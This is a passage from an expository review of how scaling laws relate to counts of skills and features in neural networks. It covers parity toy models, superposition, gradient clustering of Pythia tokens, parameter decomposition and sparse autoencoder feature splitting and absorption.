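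They propose that the cause is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a task that appears a tenth as often progresses a tenth as fast. A simpler rule, SignGD, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. Until the common task is learned, its larger gradients determine nearly all the signs. Its gradients then vanish, so the rarer task determines the signs and progresses at full speed. Adam, the optimiser used in the parity experiments, behaves somewhere between gradient descent and SignGD.

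In the extreme case, the network learns skills one after another, each in the same amount of time. The loss exponent for training steps is then a, the same as for parameters, instead of a/(1+a). The domino effect is therefore another way to reconcile the quantization model with the refitted Chinchilla exponents, but it leads to a different predicted count. It brings the two exponents close together while leaving the count proportional to N and the rank-frequency slope at 1.35. Supposing instead that rarer skills need more parameters lowers the predicted count to about N^0.60.

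*Physics of Skill Learning* also repeated multitask sparse parity with four settings of Adam. The scaling exponents for both steps and parameters changed with the setting. For the settings that trained best, they tended to lie between a/(1+a) and a, and matched neither formula exactly. A scaling exponent therefore depends partly on the optimiser, even when the skills and their frequencies are fixed.

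The same work includes a more abstract model in which each of 1,000 skills corresponds to a direction in the space of parameters, and the network's level at a skill is how far training has moved it in that direction. When there are fewer parameters than skills, the directions overlap, and learning one skill may make the network worse at another. With a rank-frequency slope of 1, the loss fell with a parameter exponent of about 0.34, close to Chinchilla's, whereas the quantization model predicts 0. The match with Chinchilla is at one chosen slope in a very simple system. Although the total number of skills is known exactly, the number "learned" depends on the level chosen as the threshold.

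### A feature count that depends on the threshold

Features behave similarly in the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained for their superposition theory. Each network compresses a list of n feature strengths into m numbers and is trained to rebuild the list from them. Each feature has a vector of m weights that both stores the feature and reads it out. A vector of length 1 can reproduce a feature at its original strength, and a vector of length 0 means that the network does not represent the feature. The represented features can therefore be counted by counting the vectors that are long enough.

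Liu and colleagues used weight decay to choose between weak and strong superposition. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every vector slightly at each training step. Common features appear often enough for training to restore their vectors, but the vectors of rare features shrink to zero. For strong superposition, the team reversed the rule to pull every vector towards length 1, so even rare features kept a vector.

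Under weak superposition, the lengths cluster near 0 and near 1, so a threshold of 1/2 separates them. In the ideal case, m vectors exceed it. The networks came closest to this ideal with a weight decay of about 0.5. Stronger decay removed features that would have fitted, so the count could fall below m or even stop rising with width.

Under strong superposition, nearly every vector passes the threshold of 1/2. The vectors' lengths form two groups, one slightly below 1 and one slightly above, with the most common features in the longer group. Features with vectors longer than 1 count as strongly represented, and their number stayed close to the m²/2 limit until it reached n. The table applies these rules to 1,000 features. Widths of 39 and 100 were among those trained, and the values for width 20 are interpolated.

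| Width m | Weak superposition, longer than 1/2 | Strong superposition, longer than 1/2 | Strong superposition, longer than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | About 1,000 | About 200 |
| 39 | 39 | About 1,000 | About 760 |
| 100 | 100 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

At a width of 100, m²/2 would be 5,000, so the limit no longer binds and all 1,000 features can be strongly represented.

Between widths of 20 and 100, the strongly superposed network's feature count stays the same by one threshold and grows fivefold by the other. The weakly superposed network's count also grows fivefold, so that growth alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of network. The absolute counts would help, because 200 features cannot fit in 20 dimensions without overlap. An intermediate width would also help, because from 20 to 39 the strongly superposed network's count of strongly represented features nearly quadruples,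 while the weakly superposed network's count only doubles.

There is a reason to take the threshold of 1 seriously. Vectors longer than 1 had mean squared overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, while shorter ones overlapped more. But Liu and colleagues concede that sorting features into strong and weak is an oversimplification, and that the space a feature gets may really decrease continuously with its frequency. If so, the m²/2 figure counts the features on one side of a line drawn through a continuum. (The two groups also lie close together on either side of 1, so a modest error in measuring lengths could move many features across.)

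Liu and colleagues tested feature frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and linearly in larger toy networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Under strong superposition, the width exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, all close to the predicted 1. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss, as the theory predicts. The loss also closely matched the combined frequency of the features the network had dropped, although it was slightly higher because the networks did not keep exactly the most common ones.

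### Skills built from other skills

The subtasks in multitask sparse parity are independent, unlike real skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) extended the task in *On the creation of narrow AI* by letting several control bits be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits used by the subtasks whose control bits are on. They trained networks on four basic subtasks with four task bits each, and on a composite subtask that combined all 16 bits.

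When the training data contained all five subtasks in equal amounts, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite one, after learning the basic ones. When the data contained only composite examples, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples, though the successful networks had typically needed no more than 200 million. A likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four basic parities and the second layer combines them, so the network never has to find a 16-bit parity from scratch. Only 19 of 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded, and they learned more slowly.

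The quantization model orders skills by how often they are useful. All five subtasks were equally common here, yet the networks that learned the composite always learned it later than the others, and 13 of the 40 networks did not learn it at all. The 40 networks differed only in their random seeds, so a count of learned subtasks would have varied even among networks of the same size. The correct total is also unclear. A network that reuses the basic parities has four parity skills and a way of combining them, which could count as a fifth skill or as a small addition to the other four.

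One also could not count these skills by looking for separate parts of the network. In a version with two groups of subtasks, the same authors removed as many neurons as they could while keeping one group's composite skill recoverable with a little retraining. The network often kept part of the other group's composite skill too, because the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared depended heavily on the random seed. The authors call the task fairly contrived and do not claim that dependencies are as strong in real data.

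A composite parity is itself the parity of a larger set of bits. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) avoids this by combining local parities with NAND, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Moving a parity to another place in the hierarchy generally changes the answer, so the task cannot be reduced to a single parity. But the network receives neither the hierarchy nor the intermediate results and may solve the task in another way, so knowing the subtasks in the data does not guarantee knowing the skills in the network.

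### Features that appear before the loss falls

Even when learning a single parity, a network makes progress while its loss is flat. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network on this plateau is searching at random for the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but no network did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the random starting weights, and changed little when the same starting network was trained on different examples.

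Their mathematical analysis explains why. On average, the gradients are slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others, and training gradually amplifies this difference. The network makes steady progress that doesn't show in the loss or the error rate. They proved that an idealised network's error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training before it succeeds, when guessing gives 50%.

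Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for recognisable features during such plateaus. They trained small transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search, and on six of these the loss showed a clear slow phase followed by a fast one. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from a network's activations. In the addition task, for example, probes could predict the carry (the digit passed from one column to the next) for early digits before the loss fell. They call features that appear in the slow phase "quiet features".

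To check whether the networks used these features, the researchers erased the direction a probe had found and measured the loss again. As a control, they erased random directions.

| Task | Feature erased | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | Carry | Below 0.000001 | 0.031 | Below 0.000001 |
| 16-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
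| 32-bit addition | Next bit of the first number | Below 0.000001 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

Most of the features mattered, but the one in the second row, the next bit of the first number, was essential only in the 32-bit network. A probe could also read it in the 16-bit network, but erasing it there made no difference. A count of readable features would therefore include it in both networks, even though it affects the loss in only one.

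Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss had fallen. Naidu and colleagues suggest the networks may switch to other representations, but didn't investigate this. A feature count could therefore rise while the loss is flat and fall while the loss improves, which is the opposite of what a feature-allocation explanation requires.

The derivation of the quantization model counts a skill only when the loss on its tokens falls. An interpretability tool would also detect quiet features, the parts of skills that the network has not yet completed. In a network learning many skills of different frequencies, the unfinished skills are mostly rare, so quiet features would add entries mainly at the rare end of the rank-frequency curve. The count would still grow at the right rate with network size if quiet features made up the same share of every network's features, but these toy experiments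 give no reason to expect a constant share. Two networks with the same loss could also have different counts because one is closer to completing its next skills.

### From toy networks to language models

The toy networks show that both mechanisms can produce scaling laws. Learning discrete skills produces them when the skills are independent, all-or-nothing and occur with power-law frequencies, but Michaud and colleagues built those properties into their data. They describe the result as a proof of concept for data with the right structure. Overlapping features produce scaling laws for many frequency distributions, but Liu and colleagues obtained the overlap by altering the training rule. Language models show heavy overlap without that alteration. Liu and colleagues did not study why, though they suggest that the usual language-modelling loss may encourage it.

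A growing number of skills and a fixed number of features can both produce a power law, so success in a toy network can't show which mechanism produces it in a language model. Toy networks also differ from language models in how their losses are distributed. In multitask sparse parity, a subtask's loss is either near chance or near zero, but Michaud and colleagues found no such division in the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens.

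Toy networks may be more useful for testing the counting methods, since the right answer is known. Michaud and colleagues applied gradient clustering, their method for finding skills in language models, to the 500 parity subtasks. It gave a rank-frequency slope of about 1.1 instead of the 1.4 they had built in.

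## Counting skills in language models from token losses and gradients

The parity networks had a known number of skills because Michaud and colleagues built the data from 500 subtasks. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers have to start from its behaviour on ordinary text to count its skills. Counting also assumes that skills are discrete. If a network improves gradually at everything, a method can still sort its behaviour into groups, but the number of groups will depend on the criterion used to separate them.

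### How the loss on single tokens changes with size

All-or-nothing learning should be easiest to see on single tokens, since averaging over many tokens would hide it. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The models have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings. If predicting a token requires a single skill, the loss on that token should stay flat up to some model size and then be much lower at every larger size.

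Some tokens behave this way, but on most the loss falls at several model sizes, and on some it declines gradually over the whole range. Michaud and colleagues place tokens on a spectrum and name its two ends with terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on one skill, as some inherited diseases depend on one gene, and a polygenic token depends on many skills that each lower its loss a little.

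Seven model sizes show only roughly where a drop in loss happens. Neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so a drop that looks sudden could be spread over more than a doubling of the parameters. In the quantization model, a network 2.6 times larger also has 2.6 times as many skills. If a token needs five skills and the network learns all five between two neighbouring sizes, the token's loss curve will show a single drop, so a sharp curve could reflect one skill or several.

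Chance could also produce sharp curves. The comparison used one training run per size, and the published curves are extreme examples from a large set. If random variation between runs gave one token in 100,000 a sharp-looking drop, 10 million tokens would include about 100 such drops. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the drops could be noise, and say that several runs at each size, with different random seeds, would allow a better test.

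Another difficulty is that skills are easiest to identify on tokens that a model has clearly mastered, and these tokens contribute little to its mean loss. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and their share grows with model size. But most of the mean loss comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000. Some of those tokens are probably unpredictable for any model.

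### Whether a loss curve could contradict the theory

With seven model sizes, any gradual decline in loss fits the polygenic reading. A loss curve that never rises is a sum of downward steps, at most one for each of the six intervals between sizes, and we can call each step a skill or several skills learned together.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories presuppose the quantization hypothesis. They call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption, and say that there may be nothing discrete underlying what networks learn. They also say that scaling might completely change what a network learns instead of adding to it. They concede that a smooth underlying process could be the simpler explanation, since the alternative is to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden steps.

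Some patterns across tokens could be evidence against the idea that extra parameters only add skills. If the idea is right, the loss on a token, averaged over several training runs, should not keep rising with model size. Loss should also fall at the same model size for all tokens that need the same skill. Testing this second prediction requires an independent way to tell which tokens share a skill, because grouping them by the size at which their loss falls would assume that the prediction is true.

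Polygenic tokens also weaken the prediction about frequencies. When each token depends on one skill and all skills lower the loss equally, the rank-frequency slope must be 1 + a, where a is the loss exponent. When a token depends on many skills, each skill's frequency multiplied by the average amount it lowers the loss must follow that slope instead. The frequencies alone could fall more steeply if rare skills help more on the tokens where they apply, or less steeply if rare skills help less. A researcher would therefore need to measure each skill's effect on the loss as well as its frequency.

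### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

A separate observation about benchmark tasks supported the idea of sudden learning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from small models would fail to predict it. Discrete skills would explain such abilities. A task would improve suddenly if its skills were close together in the learning order, and gradually if they were spread out.

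Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose that a model's loss per token on some task is L. The probability that it gives the correct token is then e^(−L). If the answer has five tokens and the score requires all five to be right, the expected accuracy is about e^(−5L), treating the tokens as independent. (Schaeffer and colleagues say that this assumption is false but gives results that resemble the published curves.)

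The following table uses the reducible losses from the refitted Chinchilla formula as though they were the losses per token on such a task.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of five correct tokens | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.77 | 17% | 0.01% | 4.1 |
| 100 million | 0.80 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
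| 10 billion | 0.16 | 85% | 45% | 0.7 |

The loss falls by the same proportion in each row, and the number of wrong tokens declines steadily. Accuracy on the whole answer is close to zero for the two smaller models and then rises quickly. The smallest model gets about one answer in 7,000 right, so it would probably get none right on a test with 1,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

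They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities hand-labelled in a previous study appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other, used for multiple-choice questions, only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the sudden improvements disappeared.

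This argument doesn't explain the sharp curves on single tokens, because the loss on a single token has no threshold. Let z be the log-odds of the correct token, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the total probability of all other tokens. The loss is then log(1 + e^(−z)), and raising z by 1 lowers the loss by at most 1. If the loss drops by 5 between two neighbouring models, the log-odds must therefore have risen by at least 5. The choice of metric did not create such a drop, though it could still be noise.

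Schaeffer and colleagues' results are compatible with discrete skills for another reason: their explanation starts from a loss that falls smoothly with size, and the quantization model also predicts a smooth loss when averaged over enough tokens with different skills. But their results do remove much of the outside evidence for sudden learning. Michaud and colleagues accept this, and cite the work when they write that gradual scaling seems typical of language models.

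The dispute has since shifted towards differences between training runs. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth away some jumps, but others persist as bimodal distributions across random seeds, meaning that some networks of a given size have the ability, others lack it, and few fall in between. In a small example of how much the seed can matter, the parity networks learned a composite skill in 27 of 40 runs.

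Averaging over seeds could hide discreteness in the same way as averaging over tokens. Suppose that half the models of a given size have a loss of 8 bits on a token and the other half have a loss of 0.5 bits. Their mean loss is 4.25 bits, and it declines gradually as the share of successful runs grows with model size. If learning were gradual, the losses of individual runs would cluster around 4.25 bits. Both cases can produce the same smooth mean, but the spread of losses across runs would distinguish them.

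### Clustering tokens by their gradients

To count skills, or at least measure their frequencies, Michaud and colleagues propose using gradients to find tokens that use the same skill. The gradient of the loss on a token gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on that loss. If a network uses the same internal mechanism for two tokens, adjusting that mechanism should affect both losses in similar ways, whereas if it uses different mechanisms, the large entries in the two gradients should correspond to different parameters.

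Their method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, works as follows:

1. Select tokens that the model already predicts well, and compute the gradient of the loss for each.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, which leaves only its direction.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Convert each angle to an angular similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
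5. Use spectral clustering to divide the tokens into a chosen number of groups.

To illustrate the middle steps, suppose a network has only three parameters, and the gradients are (3, 4, 0) for token A, (0.08, 0.06, 0) for token B and (0, 0, 2) for token C. Dividing each gradient by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine between A and B is 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees and an angular similarity of 0.91. Token C is perpendicular to both, so its similarity to each is 0.5. A and B count as similar even though A's gradient is 50 times longer than B's.

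Ignoring the gradient's length makes sense for tokens that the model predicts well. The gradient of a token's loss equals the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct token. As p approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but its direction still shows which parameters affect the prediction. Without dividing each gradient by its length, differences in the model's confidence would hide this information.

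Spectral clustering treats the similarities between tokens as the strengths of links. It builds a matrix from these links and uses the matrix's eigenvectors to give each token new coordinates that place strongly linked tokens close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then divides the tokens into as many groups as the experimenter chooses.

Michaud and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 tokens, using the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million non-embedding parameters. Each token had a loss below 0.1, so the model gave the correct token a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the same text, because such tokens are very common and the method had trouble grouping them. They also left out the gradients of the embedding parameters, which may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation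 between them.

In the main run, Michaud and colleagues asked for 400 clusters, an average of 25 tokens each. They describe cluster 50 as incrementing numerical sequences. Its tokens are various numbers that each continue a numbered list or a similar series. In cluster 100, the model predicts line breaks in text with a limited line length. Both are plausible skills, but the number cluster is more convincing evidence for the method because its tokens follow the same rule even though they are different numbers.

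Most clusters are less abstract and consist largely of cases where the model predicts the same token, although Michaud and colleagues report that these cases usually share a further reason for the prediction. When they inspected the clusters, many looked coherent, but not all. In a second run, on a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster was the word "time" after "Once upon a", which could be called a skill or a memorised phrase. Another was the comma after phrases such as "A few moments later", which could be part of a broader skill of punctuating sentences. The requested number of clusters affects how finely the method divides such cases.

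### Measuring the slope of the skill frequencies

If each cluster represents a skill, its size estimates how often the model uses that skill. Michaud and colleagues ranked the clusters by size. They did not know how many clusters to use, so they repeated the clustering with many different numbers and plotted all the curves of size against rank together. They then measured the slope of the envelope, the outer edge that the curves form together, between ranks 100 and 1,000. It was 1.24, while the exponent of 0.083 that they had fitted to the Pythia losses implied 1.08.

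They regard this as rough agreement, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, based on simulations with artificial gradients. They created 1,000 groups whose sizes followed a known power law, gave each group its own average gradient and added random noise. With 1,000 dimensions and a lot of noise, the curves resembled those from the language model. Across eight true slopes from 0.8 to 1.5, the measured slope rose with the true slope, but with errors of about 0.2.

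The parity networks were a harder test because their gradients came from actual training. The method estimated a slope of 1.1 instead of the true 1.4, even though the skills in this problem are clearly separate.

An uncertainty of 0.2 is large compared with the differences between the predictions. The expected 1.08 also comes from an exponent fitted without a floor, and one fitted with a floor implies a steeper line.

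| Prediction | Slope | Distance from the measured 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, Pythia mean loss without a floor | 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Quantization model, refitted Chinchilla exponent with a floor | 1.35 | 0.11 |
| The same, if rarer skills need more parameters | 1.58 | 0.34 |
| Zipf's law for word frequencies | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The prediction with a floor, 1.35, is slightly closer to the measured slope than the 1.08 that Michaud and colleagues tested, but the measurement can't distinguish the two. The Chinchilla exponent also comes from other models and other training text, so it is only a rough guide to what subtracting a floor might do for Pythia. If the method underestimates the slope by 0.3 on language models, as it did on parity, the true value is 1.54, and the version in which rarer skills need more parameters fits best.

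The table includes Zipf's law because most clusters contain a single predicted token. Grouping tokens only by the word they predict would produce cluster sizes that follow word frequencies, with a slope near 1. That slope differs from the measured value by 0.24, barely more than the stated minimum uncertainty. The agreement with the theory would be stronger evidence if this simpler explanation were ruled out.

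The envelope can also produce a power law when the clustering finds no structure. Suppose the clustering always divided the 10,000 tokens into equal groups. With 100 clusters, each would contain 100 tokens, and with 1,000 clusters, each would contain 10. The outer edge of all these curves would fall from 100 tokens at rank 100 to 10 tokens at rank 1,000, which is a power law with slope 1. The simulations suggest that the envelope still depends on the true slope, but a pull towards 1 could partly explain why parity's slope of 1.4 was measured as 1.1.

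The clusters at the end of the range also contain very few tokens. The first 1,000 clusters contain at most 10,000 tokens in total, so the smallest cannot have more than 10. If a single clustering followed the measured slope from rank 100 to rank 1,000, its thousandth cluster could have no more than two. If the clusters near that end had one token each instead of two, the slope between the two ranks would be steeper by 0.30, which is more than the difference between the predictions with and without a floor.

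More tokens would help, but the clustering compares every pair of tokens, so ten times as many tokens would require 100 times as many comparisons. For 10,000 tokens, it made about 50 million comparisons, which took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

The choice of tokens is a problem that better statistics would not fix. The method selects tokens that the smallest model already predicts almost perfectly, so it finds skills that this model already has, whereas the scaling law depends on the skills that larger models add. Michaud and colleagues' test therefore assumes that the same power law covers both groups of skills. The selection also favours tokens that depend on a single skill, which suits the clustering but makes the sample less representative of ordinary text, where most tokens seem to depend on several skills.

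Michaud and colleagues applied the method to two models, the smallest Pythia model and the children's-story model, which differ in training text as well as size. They measured a slope only for the Pythia model, so they did not measure how the number of skills grows with model size. Running the same procedure on larger models would not produce a count either, because the researcher chooses the number of clusters, and a setting of 400 would give 400 clusters for every model.

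A different test could use gradients from the 6.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to cluster the tokens it predicts well, then check the clusters against the losses of smaller models. If a cluster is a skill, its tokens should become predictable at about the same model size. This test would take a lot of computation, since each gradient is about 340 times longer than in the smallest model.

### Dividing the parameters instead of the tokens

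Gradient clustering puts every token into exactly one cluster, so it assumes that all tokens are monogenic. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. Parameter decomposition avoids it by dividing the network's parameters into pieces, where each token may use several pieces and the same piece may be used for many tokens. The pieces are meant to correspond to the network's mechanisms, so the method might replace gradient clustering for counting skills.

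*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the early methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition trains a set of components, each as large as the whole network, that add up to the original parameters. For each input, it keeps only the components with the largest estimated influence on the output. A related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, reconstructs the gradients of individual samples from a few directions in parameter space. This resembles gradient clustering, except that one sample can combine several directions.

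Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) say in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that the attribution-based method was impractical because it needed a lot of computation and depended heavily on its settings. Their replacement uses much smaller pieces and learns which ones each input needs. At first they demonstrated it only on models slightly larger than those used before. By November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* had applied a version of it to GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI.

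Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed nearly all of a small language model, leaving out only the embeddings. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the embeddings, so it is close in size to the Pythia model used for gradient clustering. They write each weight matrix W as

W = U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + Δ

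Each term is a subcomponent, which measures how far the input vector extends in the direction V and adds a corresponding amount of the direction U to the output. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents don't reproduce, and training keeps it small. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms that work on overlapping features.

A second network predicts how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training checks these predictions by weakening or removing combinations of subcomponents predicted to be unnecessary. Some combinations are random, and others come from an adversarial search for those that do the most damage. The model's output should barely change in either case. A further penalty favours using few subcomponents per token.

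The requirement that any combination of unnecessary mechanisms must be removable matters for counting because it discourages the method, during training, from splitting one broad mechanism into many narrow copies. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten copies, each marked as necessary on a different tenth of the tokens. On a given token, nine copies would count as unnecessary, but some of the random combinations would leave several of them switched on. Their contributions would add to that of the necessary copy and make the output too large.

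Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents remained in use in every case, including the original, while accuracy and sparsity stayed about the same. The count therefore seems to depend more on the model being studied than on the number of subcomponents the researchers made available. Gradient clustering provides no comparable count because the experimenter chooses the number of clusters.

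The count still depends on what "in use" means. The figure of 6,500 to 7,000 includes subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens. In their main decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues instead counted subcomponents whose average importance exceeded one in a million, and found 9,972 out of 38,912. The choice of threshold seems able to change the total by 40% or more. It would matter most for rare mechanisms, which are the ones larger networks should add according to the quantization model.

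On an average token, 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents were necessary to some degree. This fits poorly with the simplest quantization model, where each token depends on a single skill, though a subcomponent need not be a skill. Two of the most active subcomponents, each necessary on over 96% of tokens, belong to different weight matrices but work together to direct attention to the previous few tokens. Counting them separately overstates the number of mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to combine subcomponents into larger components, but rarely used it in their analysis.

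Counting subcomponents can also give too low a number. Some subcomponents appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along V or directly away from it, and a count would record each of these subcomponents as one unit. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of error cancel out, or whether their balance would stay the same in a larger model.

The decomposition also loses some of the model's ability. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with every subcomponent switched on, but 2.94 with only those marked as necessary for each token. This increase of 0.23 over the original is about half the improvement that the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts from growing a network from 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which is 0.44. If rare skills account for much of this gap, the count would miss the kind of skill that scaling theories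 are about.

A longer adversarial search finds larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. They don't think complete resistance to adversarial search is necessary or even desirable. But some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents have large effects, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the subcomponents as the network's actual mechanisms.

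Treating the subcomponents as rough units anyway gives about 2,800 non-embedding parameters for each of the model's 9,972 subcomponents. The quantization model requires this ratio to stay constant as networks grow, so a similar network with 280 million non-embedding parameters should have about 100,000 subcomponents. Decomposing one network cannot test this prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a smaller language model and found that its count stayed flat as they added capacity, but that model was trained on simple stories instead of the Pile, so the two models differ in more than size.

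Parameter decomposition has since been applied to considerably larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies it to GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B, and one of its experiments covers the whole of GPT-2 small. It fixes the maximum number of components in advance, at 24,576 for GPT-2 small and 36,864 for each of the other two, even though Qwen-3-8B is about three times the size of Gemma-2-2B. To compare the number of mechanisms across sizes, one would need to count the components that remain in use, by the same threshold, in models trained on the same text.

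## How dictionary size changes the number of features found

Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness as gradient clustering, because the experimenter chooses a number in advance that affects the count. Doubling the dictionary size can produce up to twice as many latents from the same subject model.

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can match features that the smaller dictionary missed, but they can also divide up or recombine features it already had. If every extra latent matched a missed feature, a large enough dictionary would list all the features, and the effect of dictionary size would matter little.

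### Splitting, absorption and composed latents

The best-known example of feature splitting involves base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary. In a larger dictionary for the same model they found three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. The correct count could even be four if the model represents base64 in general as well as these three kinds. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar split in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent responded to tokens starting with a capital L and another to tokens starting with a lower-case l.

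The larger dictionary has room for a general latent next to the narrow ones, but the training objective discourages this. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) showed that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when some other latent is active. A latent for digits in base64 would break this rule if a general base64 latent were also active on those digits. Splitting is therefore not evidence that the subject model lacks the general feature.

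A general latent can also remain in the dictionary but fail to activate on some of the cases it should cover, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, they found a latent that activates on tokens starting with S but not on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. A separate latent for "short" activates instead, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. That component is only about a fifth as large as the general latent's, but the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect of any latent on how strongly the model favored the correct first letter. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before switching it off.

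Absorption happens because one latent for a combination of features adds a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate latents. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1, using the combined latent reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four known features and four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only together with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped activating on those inputs. The number of latents still matched the number of features, but the common feature's latent would be active on 20% of inputs instead of 25%.

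Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test detects absorption only when the general latents do not activate at all and one narrow latent has a much larger effect than any other.

Composed latents can arise even when neither feature implies the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate only one. With ten colours and ten shapes, the small dictionary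 would have 20 latents and the larger one 100.

A composed latent reduces the average number of active latents more when its parts occur together more often. If features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently, one latent for each gives an average of 0.20 active latents per token. Adding a third latent for "A and B", with the other two inactive whenever it is active, lowers the average to 0.19. If half of the tokens with A also have B, the third latent lowers the average to 0.15. As a dictionary grows, it should therefore compose features that often occur together before those that rarely do.

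### What doubling a dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues developed a way to test whether latents in a larger dictionary capture new information or describe old information in finer detail. They used eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If adding a latent lowers the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error, they call the latent novel because it carries information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent because it repeats information already in the reconstruction.

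Testing every combination would take too much computation, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. A latent in the larger dictionary counted as novel if its highest cosine similarity with any direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this measure, 657 (43%) of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary were novel relative to the 768-latent one. Two dictionaries of equal size matched on 94% of their latents, so most of the 43% comes from the difference in size.

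The remaining 879 latents resemble latents in the smaller dictionary, which has only 768. If all 768 have a counterpart, the doubling added 657 latents with new information and 111 that represent the old information in more detail. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by almost 10%. The larger autoencoder's error is 18% lower than the smaller one's original error, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement.

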